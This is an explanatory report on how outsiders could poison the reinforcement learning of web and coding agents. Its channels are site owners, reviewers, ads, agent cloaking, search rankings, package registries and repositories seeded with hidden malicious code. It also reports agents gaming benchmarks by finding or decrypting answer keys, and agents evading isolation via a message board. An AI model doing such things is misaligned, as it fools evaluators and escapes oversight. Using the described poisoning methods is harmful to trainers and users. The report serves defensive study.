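# Live websites and open-world environments as a way to poison the reinforcement learning of AI agents

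## How agents are trained on live websites

A web agent is an AI model that operates a browser for a user. It looks at the page, clicks or types, and repeats this until it has an answer or has filled the shopping cart. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task several times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Some developers build their own websites for these attempts. Others use live-web training, in which the model works on public shops, directories and booking sites whose owners have no part in the training.

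A website's owner decides what appears on it, so when an agent visits the site during training, the owner controls part of what the agent learns from and could exploit this. Environment poisoning means changing the world in which an agent trains so that it learns what the attacker wants, without access to its training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It is related to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content an agent reads and the agent treats that text as an instruction. Prompt injection acts on a finished agent while it reads the page, whereas poisoning can change the model that every later user gets.

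How much an attacker can influence training depends on what input the model receives, which of its outputs are used in the update, and where the reward comes from. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Microsoft and the University of Illinois, describes one such training procedure in detail. The procedure starts with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open model of about four billion parameters that takes in images and text.

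### Tasks and demonstrations

A task consists of a starting web address and an instruction in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues began with 292,000 tasks from an earlier collection named WebGym. They removed tasks that overlapped with the test sets, fragments of larger tasks, tasks on obscure or unstable websites, and near-duplicates. To find near-duplicates, they converted each instruction into a vector and dropped any task whose vector was too close to that of a task they had already kept. A loose similarity threshold left 15,601 tasks, which they used to produce demonstrations, and a stricter one left about 2,200 for reinforcement learning.

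Training starts with demonstrations because a small model with little browsing skill succeeds too rarely on hard tasks to learn much from its own attempts. A much larger model from the same family tried each of the 15,601 tasks four times, and GPT-4.1 picked out the successes. From these the researchers kept 412 rollouts on 70 websites, preferring the shortest success for each task, and trained the small model to imitate them. This "warm start" helped mainly on difficult tasks. On the tasks rated hard in one test set, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 22.3 points after the warm start, compared with 2.3 points without it. A model trained on 1,900 demonstrations did well at first but soon stopped improving, and it ended below the model trained on 412.

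### One shopping task, from start page to reward

In one example from *OpenWebRL*, a user asks the agent to add to the cart the cheapest black leather sofa with at least three seats and a rating of four stars or more. The example shows the agent after training, but a training attempt runs the same way and ends with a score and an update to the agent.

The training software starts a fresh browser inside an isolated container and loads the start page. The model then receives its first *observation*, consisting of a screenshot, the page's address, the window size and a list of open tabs. It responds with some reasoning and then one or more of thirteen *actions*. It can click, hover, drag, type, press keys, scroll, go to an address, go back, wait, open a tab, switch tabs, close a tab, or declare the task done. Researchers call the model in this role a *policy*, a rule that turns what the agent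 has observed into its next action and that training changes.

After each action the software takes a new screenshot and adds a short text message about what the action did. To write the message, it compares the browser before and after the action, checking which element lay under the pointer, whether the address changed, and whether a text field now contains what the agent typed. For example, it might add that a click landed on a button labelled "Search" and that a new page opened. When Yang and colleagues removed these messages, success fell by 5 to 8 points on each of three test sets. The messages also carry text chosen by whoever built the page, such as the button's label, into the model's input.

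Screenshots take up a lot of the model's limited input, so only the latest one is kept. The text messages and all of the model's written reasoning also remain. In the sofa order, a price from an earlier page therefore remains mostly through the model's own note of it, which is kept even if it is wrong.

An order like this takes many steps. In the sofa example and a similar one for a pair of clogs, the agent opens the product category, sets filters and looks at candidate products. If filtering or sorting has no effect, it goes directly to the product pages, and if a product fails one of the conditions, it returns to the results. Finally, it finds the add-to-cart button, declares the task done and gives a final answer. The complete sequence of observations and actions is called a *rollout* or trajectory. A rollout can also end because the browser fails or the agent reaches the step limit, which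 was 15 in the first phase of training and 30 in the second.

Next comes the *reward*, a single number for the whole rollout. Simple rules settle the clear cases:

- A rollout that breaks off because the model kept producing malformed commands gets −1.
- A rollout that runs out of steps, or ends without a final answer, gets 0.
- Any other properly formatted rollout goes to a *judge*, a second model that reads the rollout and decides whether the task succeeded. Success earns 1 and failure 0.

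GPT-4.1 was the judge in the main experiments. It received the instruction, the agent's final answer, the record of actions and feedback messages, and three recent screenshots. Its instructions gave the screenshots precedence when they conflicted with the record.

Yang and colleagues give an example of this working well. The task was to find the five-star dentist closest to a particular zip code, and the agent returned a name, a perfect rating and a distance of 0.2 miles, all taken from the page. The screenshots showed that the search had run for the town of Quincy, Washington, instead of the zip code, so the judge rejected the answer. The sofa task is harder to judge because the judge cannot search the shop's catalogue. It has to infer from the shop's own pages that the sofa in the cart is the cheapest, that it is leather and that buyers gave it four stars.

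### How five attempts become an update

A single score is not very informative, since a 1 may reflect skill or merely an easy task. The model therefore attempts each task five times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. The result of the comparison is the *group-relative advantage* of each rollout:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the average reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards (how widely they spread), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the five sofa attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is +2 and the four failures get −0.5 each, so a rare success counts for more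 than a common one. If all five attempts score the same, the advantages are all zero and the software discards the group. Each round of training continues until it has 48 groups with mixed results.

The update then adjusts the model's weights using every token (a word or a piece of one) that the model wrote in those rollouts. It makes tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely in the same situation, and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule stops the formula from pushing a token's probability further up once it is 28% higher than when the model produced the rollout, or further down once it is 20% lower.

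Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a successful rollout makes both the click that found the right sofa and a pointless detour ten steps earlier more likely. Over thousands of rollouts, the effect on detours should cancel out, but only if they are unrelated to the reward and so appear in failures about as often as in successes.

The *loss*, which the update tries to reduce, covers only the tokens that the model itself produced. A mask excludes the instruction, the feedback messages and the contents of the page. The model therefore does not learn to reproduce web pages, whereas in ordinary pretraining it learns to predict their text. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mask to search results, on the grounds that they are observations, which the model should not learn to generate.

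Page text still affects the weights, even though the mask stops the model from learning to imitate it. The update raises or lowers the probability of an action given everything in the model's context, including the page, so the model learns how to act when it sees similar pages.

### What the training achieved

Before any of this training, the small model solved an average of 39.3% of tasks across three test sets that use live websites. Training on the demonstrations raised the average to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.4%.

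| Stage of the 4B model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After 412 demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

WebVoyager covers 15 popular websites, Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on 136 sites, and DeepShop has 150 shopping tasks. Models also score these tests, so the decimals may not be reliable. But the test judges (GPT-4o and o4-mini) are different from the judge used in training, and the gain appears on all three sets, so it is hard to attribute to the agent having learned to score well with one particular judge. That can happen. When an untuned 8B model was the training judge, the training reward rose while success on test tasks fell.

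The whole run took about 54,000 rollouts, an average of some 25 attempts per task. The main stage needed around 300 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips, and a typical run cost about $545 in fees for the judge, which a university group can afford. Commercial agents now score far higher. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports 97.3% on Online-Mind2Web for the company's browser model, in a human evaluation that the benchmark's creators verified. OpenWebRL is a useful example because it separates the contribution of live-web reinforcement learning from that of everything else. The reinforcement learning added 16.4 points, more than the demonstrations did.

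### Other systems that learn on the live web

WebGym, the source of OpenWebRL's tasks, is also a training system. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) merged ten existing task collections and used GPT-4o to write a rubric for each task, listing the facts that a successful rollout has to establish. They also split complex tasks into simpler ones. The training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 real websites. Twenty of those sites account for about half the tasks, and the rest are spread thinly over the other sites. The judge, also GPT-4o, first selects the screenshots that seem relevant to the task and then checks the rubric's criteria one at a time. The rollout earns a reward only if it meets all of them.

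The update is simpler than OpenWebRL's. It makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and ignores failed rollouts. It still raised an 8B model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on tasks from websites the model had never visited in training. When Yang and colleagues tried a similar update in OpenWebRL, success on test tasks fell steadily to below 30%, while the group-relative update raised it above 50%. The results may differ because Bai and colleagues had enough tasks for most rollouts to be on a new one, whereas OpenWebRL reused the same 2,200.

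DeepResearcher applies the method to research questions. The agent sends queries to a live search engine and chooses which results to open, and a separate model reads the pages and passes on the relevant parts. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B model on 80,000 questions, with 16 rollouts per question and up to ten searches or page visits in each. The reward comes from a formula rather than a judge. It measures how many words the agent's answer shares with a reference answer the researchers already have, and badly formatted output gets −1. The agent scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of documents. Some servers detected the crawler and returned irrelevant content or nothing. To save on search fees, the system stored the results of each query and reused them for a period such as seven days.

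Companies train agents on live websites too. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained *OpAgent*, a system from Ant Group, with group-relative updates on a mixture of live and self-hosted websites. The team chose the sites, a language model invented the tasks, and a judge model scored the screenshots. The team dropped rollouts that ran into a login wall or a dead connection, so that the model would not learn from problems with the environment. According to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator*, the company's first browser model learned on both simulated and live websites, and Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1* (2026) advertises the live training as a distinguishing feature of the model. Models can also learn from the open web without reinforcement learning. For *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent on 203,238 live websites and trained another model to imitate the successful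 recordings.

Trainers control the pages in self-hosted benchmarks such as WebArena, a small set of websites that researchers run on their own machines. *AMBER* (2026), which trains agents on WebArena, gives every rollout its own browser session and its own copy of the site. On the live web, the trainer can isolate the browser but cannot reset the website, and Bai and colleagues point out that a shop's homepage may show different products at every visit. This is one reason projects such as *WebHarbor* (2026) rebuild real sites for offline training.

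### Where strangers come in

The people who build these systems have given plenty of attention to the instability of live websites. OpenWebRL retries failed page loads, records whether the model or the website caused a failure, and can keep a blacklist of sites that are repeatedly unreachable or hostile to automation. These measures deal with websites that break or block access, but a page that loads normally and has been adapted to influence the agent would pass these checks. Yang and colleagues discuss harms that agents might do to websites, such as scraping them against their terms or loading their servers with traffic, but not what a website might do to an agent in training.

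The trainer chooses the tasks, the scoring method and the update rule. Third parties write the content that the agent observes in screenshots, search results and the labels in feedback messages. They can also influence the reward directly in OpenWebRL and WebGym, because the judge bases its verdict on screenshots of their pages. In DeepResearcher, they cannot change the reference answer, but they still affect whether the agent finds the right answer, and so which rollouts score well. The update then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in those rollouts.

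## Who controls the web pages a training agent sees

A page on a shop's website usually has several authors. The shop writes the product description, customers write the reviews, an advertising company supplies the banner ad, and scripts from other firms run in the background. A search engine may have led the agent to the page, and other companies deliver the page to its browser. These parties can change different things, and some need much more money or knowledge to do so than others.

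### Site owners and buyers of lapsed domains

A website's owner has the most control over what an agent sees there. They can change any text, price or button, decide what happens after a click, and show different pages to different visitors. This costs them almost nothing because they already run the server. They need to know, or guess, that an agent in training will visit. If the training system is openly published, they can check whether its tasks include their site. WebGym's task list is public, and Yang and colleagues say they will release OpenWebRL's training data. Developers also reuse such lists, as OpenWebRL did with WebGym's, so a site on a published list may receive visits from later training runs. A company can keep its list secret, but the owner of a popular shop or booking site can still guess that their site is on it.

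Someone without a suitable site can sometimes buy one. Owners rent domain names, usually by the year, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name, often for an ordinary registration fee. The buyer then has an owner's powers over every address under that name, and old links and task lists still point there. To find a target, they only have to check a public task list for names that have lapsed. WebGym covers so many websites that some will probably lapse while people are still using the list. Most of these sites have very few tasks, however, and OpenWebRL's filter against obscure and unstable sites would remove many of them. (Stored datasets that consist of web addresses have the same weakness, which comes up again with closed copies.)

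### People who post reviews and comments

A commenter controls only their own words on someone else's page. They need an account, a few minutes, and knowledge of which pages agents read. In the sofa task, buyers' ratings determine which sofas have four stars, so a few reviews could change which sofa is the right answer.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) tested how well the pages an agent reads can be predicted. It studied deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with sources. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and GPT-4o-mini.

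Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on platforms where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Someone who comments on such a page can therefore reach many of the agents' users without knowing how they will phrase their questions.

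The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything on the real web. For each system and topic, they picked the user-written page that came up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to the search engine's excerpt, which was typically about 25 words long. The added words promoted an invented product. In one example, a sentence about a nonexistent restaurant, added to the excerpt from a Reddit thread, led Co-STORM to recommend the restaurant for Mexican food near Austin and cite the thread.

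| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the product, if the page was returned | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38% to 51% range in the paper's summary covers only runs in which the search returned the page. Across all runs, the range is 22% to 37%. The excerpts help the attacker because 13 added words make up a third of what the agent reads from that page. But when the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of three threads per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports still named the product. Results also varied by topic. When the search returned the page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%.

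A real attacker would find this somewhat harder. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from logs of the agents' own searches, which an outsider can only approximate by trying queries in a search engine. They also did not test how long moderators would leave such text in place. But a standard filter for unnatural text did not help, because the added sentences were more fluent than ordinary posts. After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

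All of this concerns agents that have finished training, whose weights don't change with what they read. It is still relevant to training because it shows that a stranger with a search engine and a free account can often work out which page an agent will read and add text to it.

### Advertisers and embedded scripts

An advertisement usually sits in a frame, a separate document inside the page, and the browser prevents it from changing anything outside the frame. The advertiser controls only that rectangle, but if an agent works from screenshots, the advertisement appears in them. An advertisement meant to poison training costs as much as any other, and since advertising networks let buyers choose sites or topics, the buyer does not need to know exactly which page the agent will visit.

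A script that a shop loads directly into its pages, for visitor statistics or a chat window, can rewrite any text or button on them, so whoever controls the script has almost the owner's power over every page that loads it. To get this control, an attacker has to supply a script that sites want or break into a company that supplies one. That is much harder than posting a comment, but a single script may run on thousands of sites.

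Some advertising already targets AI agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, found a major news publisher that sent a special page to every visitor identifying itself as an AI agent or crawler. An intermediary company had produced the page, which carried a bank's sponsored text. Ordinary browsers, and visitors using the name of Google's search crawler, received the publisher's page without the sponsored text.

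### People who manipulate search rankings

An attacker can also publish their own page and try to get it into the search results. This matters most for agents such as DeepResearcher, which find their own sources. An OpenWebRL task begins at a fixed address, although the agent can leave it.

Getting a page to rank highly is difficult, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it supports an industry of more than $80 billion a year. The attacker must also guess what the agent will search for. If the attacker succeeds, the effect can be large. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted forged documents into the search results of several agents and let an AI attacker improve its forgeries over three rounds. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 88% to between 9% and 21%. The effect varied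 greatly by model, and GLM-5.1 started at 92% and stayed near 80% in five of six conditions. The researchers placed the documents in the results themselves, so these figures don't account for the difficulty of ranking. In training, a page might need to rank well only briefly, because search results can be reused. DeepResearcher stored them for periods such as a week, so a page that ranked well for one day could keep appearing in rollouts for several more.

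### Anyone on the network path

Most websites encrypt their traffic, so an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network cannot rewrite a page unless the browser accepts a false certificate. Companies whose services the site or the trainer uses are a more realistic risk. Many sites use a content delivery network, which decrypts requests and answers them from its own servers. Two such companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, together serve 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues measured. A trainer may also rent proxies or browsers. Yang and colleagues ran their training browsers in their own containers but used a commercial browser service for the official test scores.

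A dishonest employee or an intruder at such a company could alter pages from many sites at once. A company that rents out browsers also knows which traffic belongs to the trainer, because the trainer is its customer. But this is probably the hardest position for an outsider to reach.

Zhao and Cui (2026), in *Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation*, show what someone in that position could do to an already trained agent. They sent the traffic of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, through their proxy and replaced the BBC's homepage with a fake one. When it ran on GPT-5-mini, the agent summarised the fake headlines as news. When it ran on GPT-5.4, it reported that this was not the normal homepage and suggested that something on the network might be rewriting it. These are single demonstrations without success rates, and the researchers had set up the agent's machine to use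 their proxy.

### Cloaking

Cloaking means serving different versions of a page to different visitors. Spammers have long used it against search engines. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a form aimed at AI agents, in which the server detects that a visitor is an agent and sends it a page with hidden instructions.

A site can recognise an automated visitor in four main ways:

- **Declared name.** Every browser sends a short text, the user-agent string, that says what software it is. Some AI services put their own name there.
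- **Network address.** Requests may come from a data centre, or from an address range that an AI company has published.
- **Technical details.** Screen size, fonts, graphics and the way the browser sets up an encrypted connection differ between systems.
- **Behaviour.** Programs type, scroll and move the pointer differently from people.

The easiest way for a site to recognize an AI agent is by the name it declares in its user-agent string. In October 2025 the security company SPLX built a page about an invented person that used only this string to decide which version to show. OpenAI's Atlas browser repeated the false, hostile biography meant for AI visitors.

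Chen and colleagues measured how common this is. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 different names, and compared each response with the one the same software got under the name Chrome. Under the name ChatGPT-User, it got the same page on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most of the alterations had nothing to do with AI, since an unknown bot also got altered pages, typically shorter or simpler ones, on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites, including the news publisher, sent AI visitors text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the Chrome version. Hostile cloaking therefore seems rare so far, but the study could detect only cloaking that depends on the declared name. An agent in training can use the name Chrome, and a site would then have to recognise it by other signs.

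Those signs can be very reliable. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded about 1,000 visits from each of seven AI browsing agents, as well as visits from 56 students. A classifier that used only typing, scrolling and mouse movement told the agents from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999 (1 means no misses and no false alarms). A classifier that used only technical details of the browser scored 0.82. Some of the differences are easy to see, such as ChatGPT Agent pasting text with the Windows and Linux shortcut even when its browser reported running on a Mac. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven agents. Developers could make their agents behave more like people, but few have had a reason to do this in training.

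A training run may stand out even more. OpenWebRL ran up to 100 browsers at once, all with a window of 1,280 by 1,000 pixels, and attempted each task five times. A furniture shop might see five new visitors with identical windows, all looking for the cheapest black leather sofa with at least three seats. None of these studies tested whether a site can distinguish training from ordinary agent use, but a pattern like this would make that easier. A site can also alter its content to identify visitors, a method that *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) applies to scrapers that hide their identity.

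If the trainer later notices the agent behaving oddly and opens the site to check, the site sends them the clean page because they use a normal browser on an office network and move the mouse like a person. The owner may also have removed the altered version when the training visits stopped. With search-engine cloaking, as Chen and colleagues note, people who clicked on a result saw the cloaked page themselves. An agent's user sees only its answer, and no user is present during training.

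The best evidence is therefore whatever the trainer saved during the rollout. Comparing it with a fresh copy is difficult because pages change often. When Chen and colleagues compared two visits that both identified themselves as Chrome, 7.2% of sites appeared to treat them differently. They reduced this to 0.9% by making several visits within a minute or two and subtracting the page's normal variation, and their method still found 97% of the differences they had planted in a test. A trainer could run a similar check during training, but it would catch a cloaking site only if the second browser differed from the agent's in the feature the site used to choose which page to serve, and the trainer would not know which feature that was.

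### Site operators who feed junk to bots

Some site operators already give AI visitors bad content on purpose, usually because they are angry about the traffic. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) says that bots from Meta and Anthropic sent waves of pointless requests in a single week, and that most bots ignore the file that sets a site's rules for crawlers.

Website owners can now easily serve junk to bots. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads unwanted bots into a maze of AI-generated pages. Site owners can turn it on with a single switch, even on free accounts. According to *AI Data Poisoning* on Schneier on Security, Cloudflare doesn't simply block the bots because the operator would learn that the site had detected them.

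The Labyrinth's pages are unrelated to the site's content, but other tools aim to do damage. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, which answers every request with newly generated text that resembles technical documentation and program code but contains errors in meaning. Another tool, Iocaine, sends strings of words and endless links to waste the crawler's resources. Slides from a 2026 meeting of the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, mention the *Journal of Astrological Big Data Ecology*, a collection of fictional scholarly articles that its makers hope will end up in training data.

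The operators want to make models worse or drive crawlers away, not to teach models any specific behaviour. They mostly have in mind crawlers that collect text for pretraining. The companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or keep, so it is unknown how much of the junk reaches a model.

Junk is probably a minor problem for agents that learn by reinforcement. The links into Cloudflare's maze are invisible to people, so an agent that works from screenshots would rarely follow one, although an agent that reads the page's code might. An agent that enters the maze will usually fail its task. If all five attempts fail, OpenWebRL discards the group, so the maze mainly wastes computing time. Documentation with plausible errors could do more harm to an agent that is learning to write code.

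### How often a training run would meet one site

An outsider's influence depends partly on how many rollouts reach their page. OpenWebRL reports 54,000 rollouts across 2,200 tasks, or about 24.5 per task. A site that appears in ten of those tasks would receive roughly 245 rollouts, or 0.45% of the total, if all tasks are sampled equally often and every attempt at those ten tasks visits the site.

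Filtering can raise or lower a site's share of the rollouts. Removing obscure and unstable sites before training cuts their share to zero and increases the share of every remaining site. Only groups with mixed results lead to an update, and these contain 33,600 rollouts over the 140 rounds of the two phases. If all 245 rollouts from the site were in mixed groups, they would make up 0.73% of that total. If the agent always succeeded or always failed on the ten tasks, none of the site's rollouts would contribute to an update. An attacker who can make some attempts succeed and others fail may therefore gain influence over the update, which depends on how the algorithm compares those attempts.

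Popular sites get far more visits. If WebGym's twenty largest sites also supplied half of OpenWebRL's tasks, each would average 55 tasks and about 1,350 rollouts, or 2.5% of the run. The actual share may be lower, since Yang and colleagues removed near-duplicate tasks. Only a site's owner, or someone with similar access, could use all of those visits, while someone who reviews a single product, such as a sofa, reaches only the rollouts that open that product's page.

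## Repositories and services shared by many runs

The owner of a shop's website can influence only the rollouts that visit the site. Public code repositories, package registries and search engines reach many more rollouts, because many training runs use the same ones. Agents also leave text on such services, so an agent in training may read text written by earlier agents as well as by people.

### What a coding agent reads

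A repository holds a software project's code and documentation, and usually the history of every change. People report bugs in *issues*, which anyone with a free account can open on most public projects. To fix a bug, a contributor submits a change, which the maintainers accept or reject.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how trainers turn this material into reinforcement learning tasks. They pick an issue that someone has already fixed and restore the repository to its state before the fix. The agent receives the old code and the issue text and must write its own fix. The reward comes from hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed.

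Strangers write nearly all of a task built from a public repository. The instruction is usually the issue itself, whereas the shops in OpenWebRL supply the pages but not the instruction. Strangers may also write the tests that set the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline for training Alibaba's Qwen models that splits each accepted change into a fix and a set of tests, so the person who fixed the bug also wrote the tests. Getting a change accepted is much harder than opening an issue, because a maintainer has to approve it. But these pipelines collect tasks automatically and in large numbers, so an attacker could also publish their own project and hope a pipeline picks it up.

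Most projects also depend on *packages*, ready-made components that a setup script or the agent downloads from a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). If the agent has open internet access, it can also read online documentation or copy other repositories.

### Open networks, closed networks and pinned versions

If a trainer installs everything in advance and then closes the network, outsiders can no longer change what the agent reads, but anything they had already planted in the installed material appears in every attempt at the task. With an open network, the content can change from one rollout to the next, and the agent can reach pages the trainer never considered.

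Pinning is a compromise in which the setup script installs an exact version of each package instead of the newest. The run still depends on the registry, but it does not install a malicious new release. Packages have dependencies of their own, so the trainer has to pin those too.

An attack on npm in September 2025 shows that attackers can use this channel. The attacker took over a maintainer's account with a fake support email and published malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. Together, the 18 packages get more than two billion downloads a week, according to the security company Aikido. The malicious versions were available for about two hours. The attacker wanted to redirect cryptocurrency payments and had no apparent interest in AI training, but a training run that installed the newest versions during those hours, instead of pinned earlier ones, would have received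 the attacker's code.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120B model on 147 environments. They could not always cut the network connection, because setting up some tasks involves copying repositories and installing packages. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of Xiaomi's models, describes a stricter setup that also blocks other versions of packages, presumably because a later version of the package the agent has to fix already contains the fix.

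### Poisoned repositories

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker can hide malicious code where a coding agent will run it. They collected 136 clean public repositories in nine programming languages and gave the agents ordinary development tasks in them. Their automated system watched an agent do a task in the clean repository and noted which parts of the code it ran. A second model ranked those parts by how suspicious they looked, and the system hid malicious code in the least suspicious ones. If the agent noticed the code, the system used the agent's explanation to improve the disguise and tried again.

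The malicious code did one of four things, and an automatic check established whether it had worked.

| Effect of the hidden code | Successful cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sends private data to the attacker | 74 of 132 | 56% |
| Deletes important files | 72 of 132 | 55% |
| Replaces security settings or similar values | 108 of 136 | 79% |
| Plants hidden access in the software | 130 of 136 | 96% |
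| All four | 384 of 536 | 71.6% |

The researchers attacked four agents, and their overall success rate ranged from 64.7% against Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.0% against an agent running a DeepSeek model. They counted a case as a success if any attempt worked, and the system needed about eight attempts per repository to steal data or delete files. When the researchers made only one attempt against the DeepSeek agent, at a random place in the code, they stole data in 2.9% of cases and never deleted files.

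An attacker who wants to poison training usually can't practise on the target model, which also changes from week to week, so they would have to practise on a similar one. The researchers therefore kept the 384 successful repositories as a benchmark and tried them on other agents. Code that stole data still worked 59% of the time, and code that planted hidden access worked 36% of the time. Swapping the model changed the success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while swapping the software around it changed the rate by at most 9. The repositories succeeded about half as often against GLM-5.3 as against GLM-5.2 (28.4% compared with 55.7%), though newer models are not always safer.

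*Trojan Horse* tests agents that have already been trained, so it measures harm to a user's files and software, not changes to a model. During training, an agent normally works in an isolated container, which would limit the direct damage. Training could still reinforce carelessness, because the hidden code runs as part of the legitimate task. If the agent runs it and then fixes the bug, the tests pass and the rollout earns full reward, with no signal that the agent should have inspected the code first. *Trojan Horse* did not train a model on the poisoned repositories, so it is unknown how much carelessness an agent would learn from them.

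### Benchmark answers on the open web

Outsiders can also affect a run unintentionally by publishing the answers to its tasks. The best measurements of this come from benchmarks, public question sets that developers use to test models. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar et al., 2025), a Scale AI study, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA.

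An agent that finds a copy might have answered correctly without it, since the affected questions might just be easy. To test this, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. When they also limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with normal search, which suggests that newer pages on other sites contained answers or useful discussion of the questions.

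Older benchmarks leak more because people have had longer to copy them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions, many of which also appear on exam-preparation sites. In one set, MedMCQA, the open agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 84.4% of those for which its searches turned up benchmark-related addresses but no page with the question or the answer.

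Leaks also affect BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require long searches. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of five agents for searches aimed at the benchmark itself, and had a model check whether the results matched the question. They found such leaks in 2.1% to 11.2% of rollouts. Blocking the leaks lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected agent, Agents-A1, from 91.6% to 46.5% on the leaked questions and from 63.4% to 58.3% overall. Three of the other agents lost less than one point overall.

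Anthropic found a more elaborate case when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark with encrypted answers. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* that in two of the 1,266 tasks, after hundreds of failed searches, the model guessed that the question came from a benchmark and worked out which one. It then found the decryption method and password in public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. It tried the same strategy in 16 other tasks but failed for technical reasons.

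The Decoder reports rates of this behaviour of 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% for a single agent, but these figures probably include every unintended solution that was flagged, whether or not the model recognised the test. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the version with several agents and 3 additional ones in the single-agent version. Divided by 1,266, these counts round to 0.87% and 0.24%. When Anthropic removed the leaks and ran the 11 tasks again, the agents still got 8 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

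### Traces left by other agents

In the same investigation, published in March 2026, Anthropic also found that some online shops automatically create a permanent public page for each search query, with the query in the page's address. An agent working on a hard puzzle types fragments of it and its own guesses into the search boxes of many sites. These shops publish what it types, and a later agent working on the same puzzle can find those pages through a search engine. One agent that came across such pages correctly concluded that other AI agents had searched for the same puzzle and that the pages had nothing to do with the answer.

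Unlike the leaked answers above, a query page need not contain the answer. It shows what an earlier agent was looking for, which may be a good idea or a wrong guess. The 0.87% and 0.24% do not measure how often agents saw these pages. No one planned this channel, but a person who knows how a shop builds its pages can also use it by typing a query, without breaking into anything.

Researchers also publish agents' work on purpose. Pang and colleagues found agents reading evaluation logs on Hugging Face and another agent's saved rollout on GitHub. One log contained an earlier agent's final answer to the same question and a note that it was correct. A saved rollout can help an agent more than an answer key because it also shows which searches led to the answer. Han and colleagues published the complete logs of their experiments so that others could check them, but they warn that doing so can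 spread benchmark answers further.

Agents can also deliberately create a shared channel. The independent evaluator METR found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

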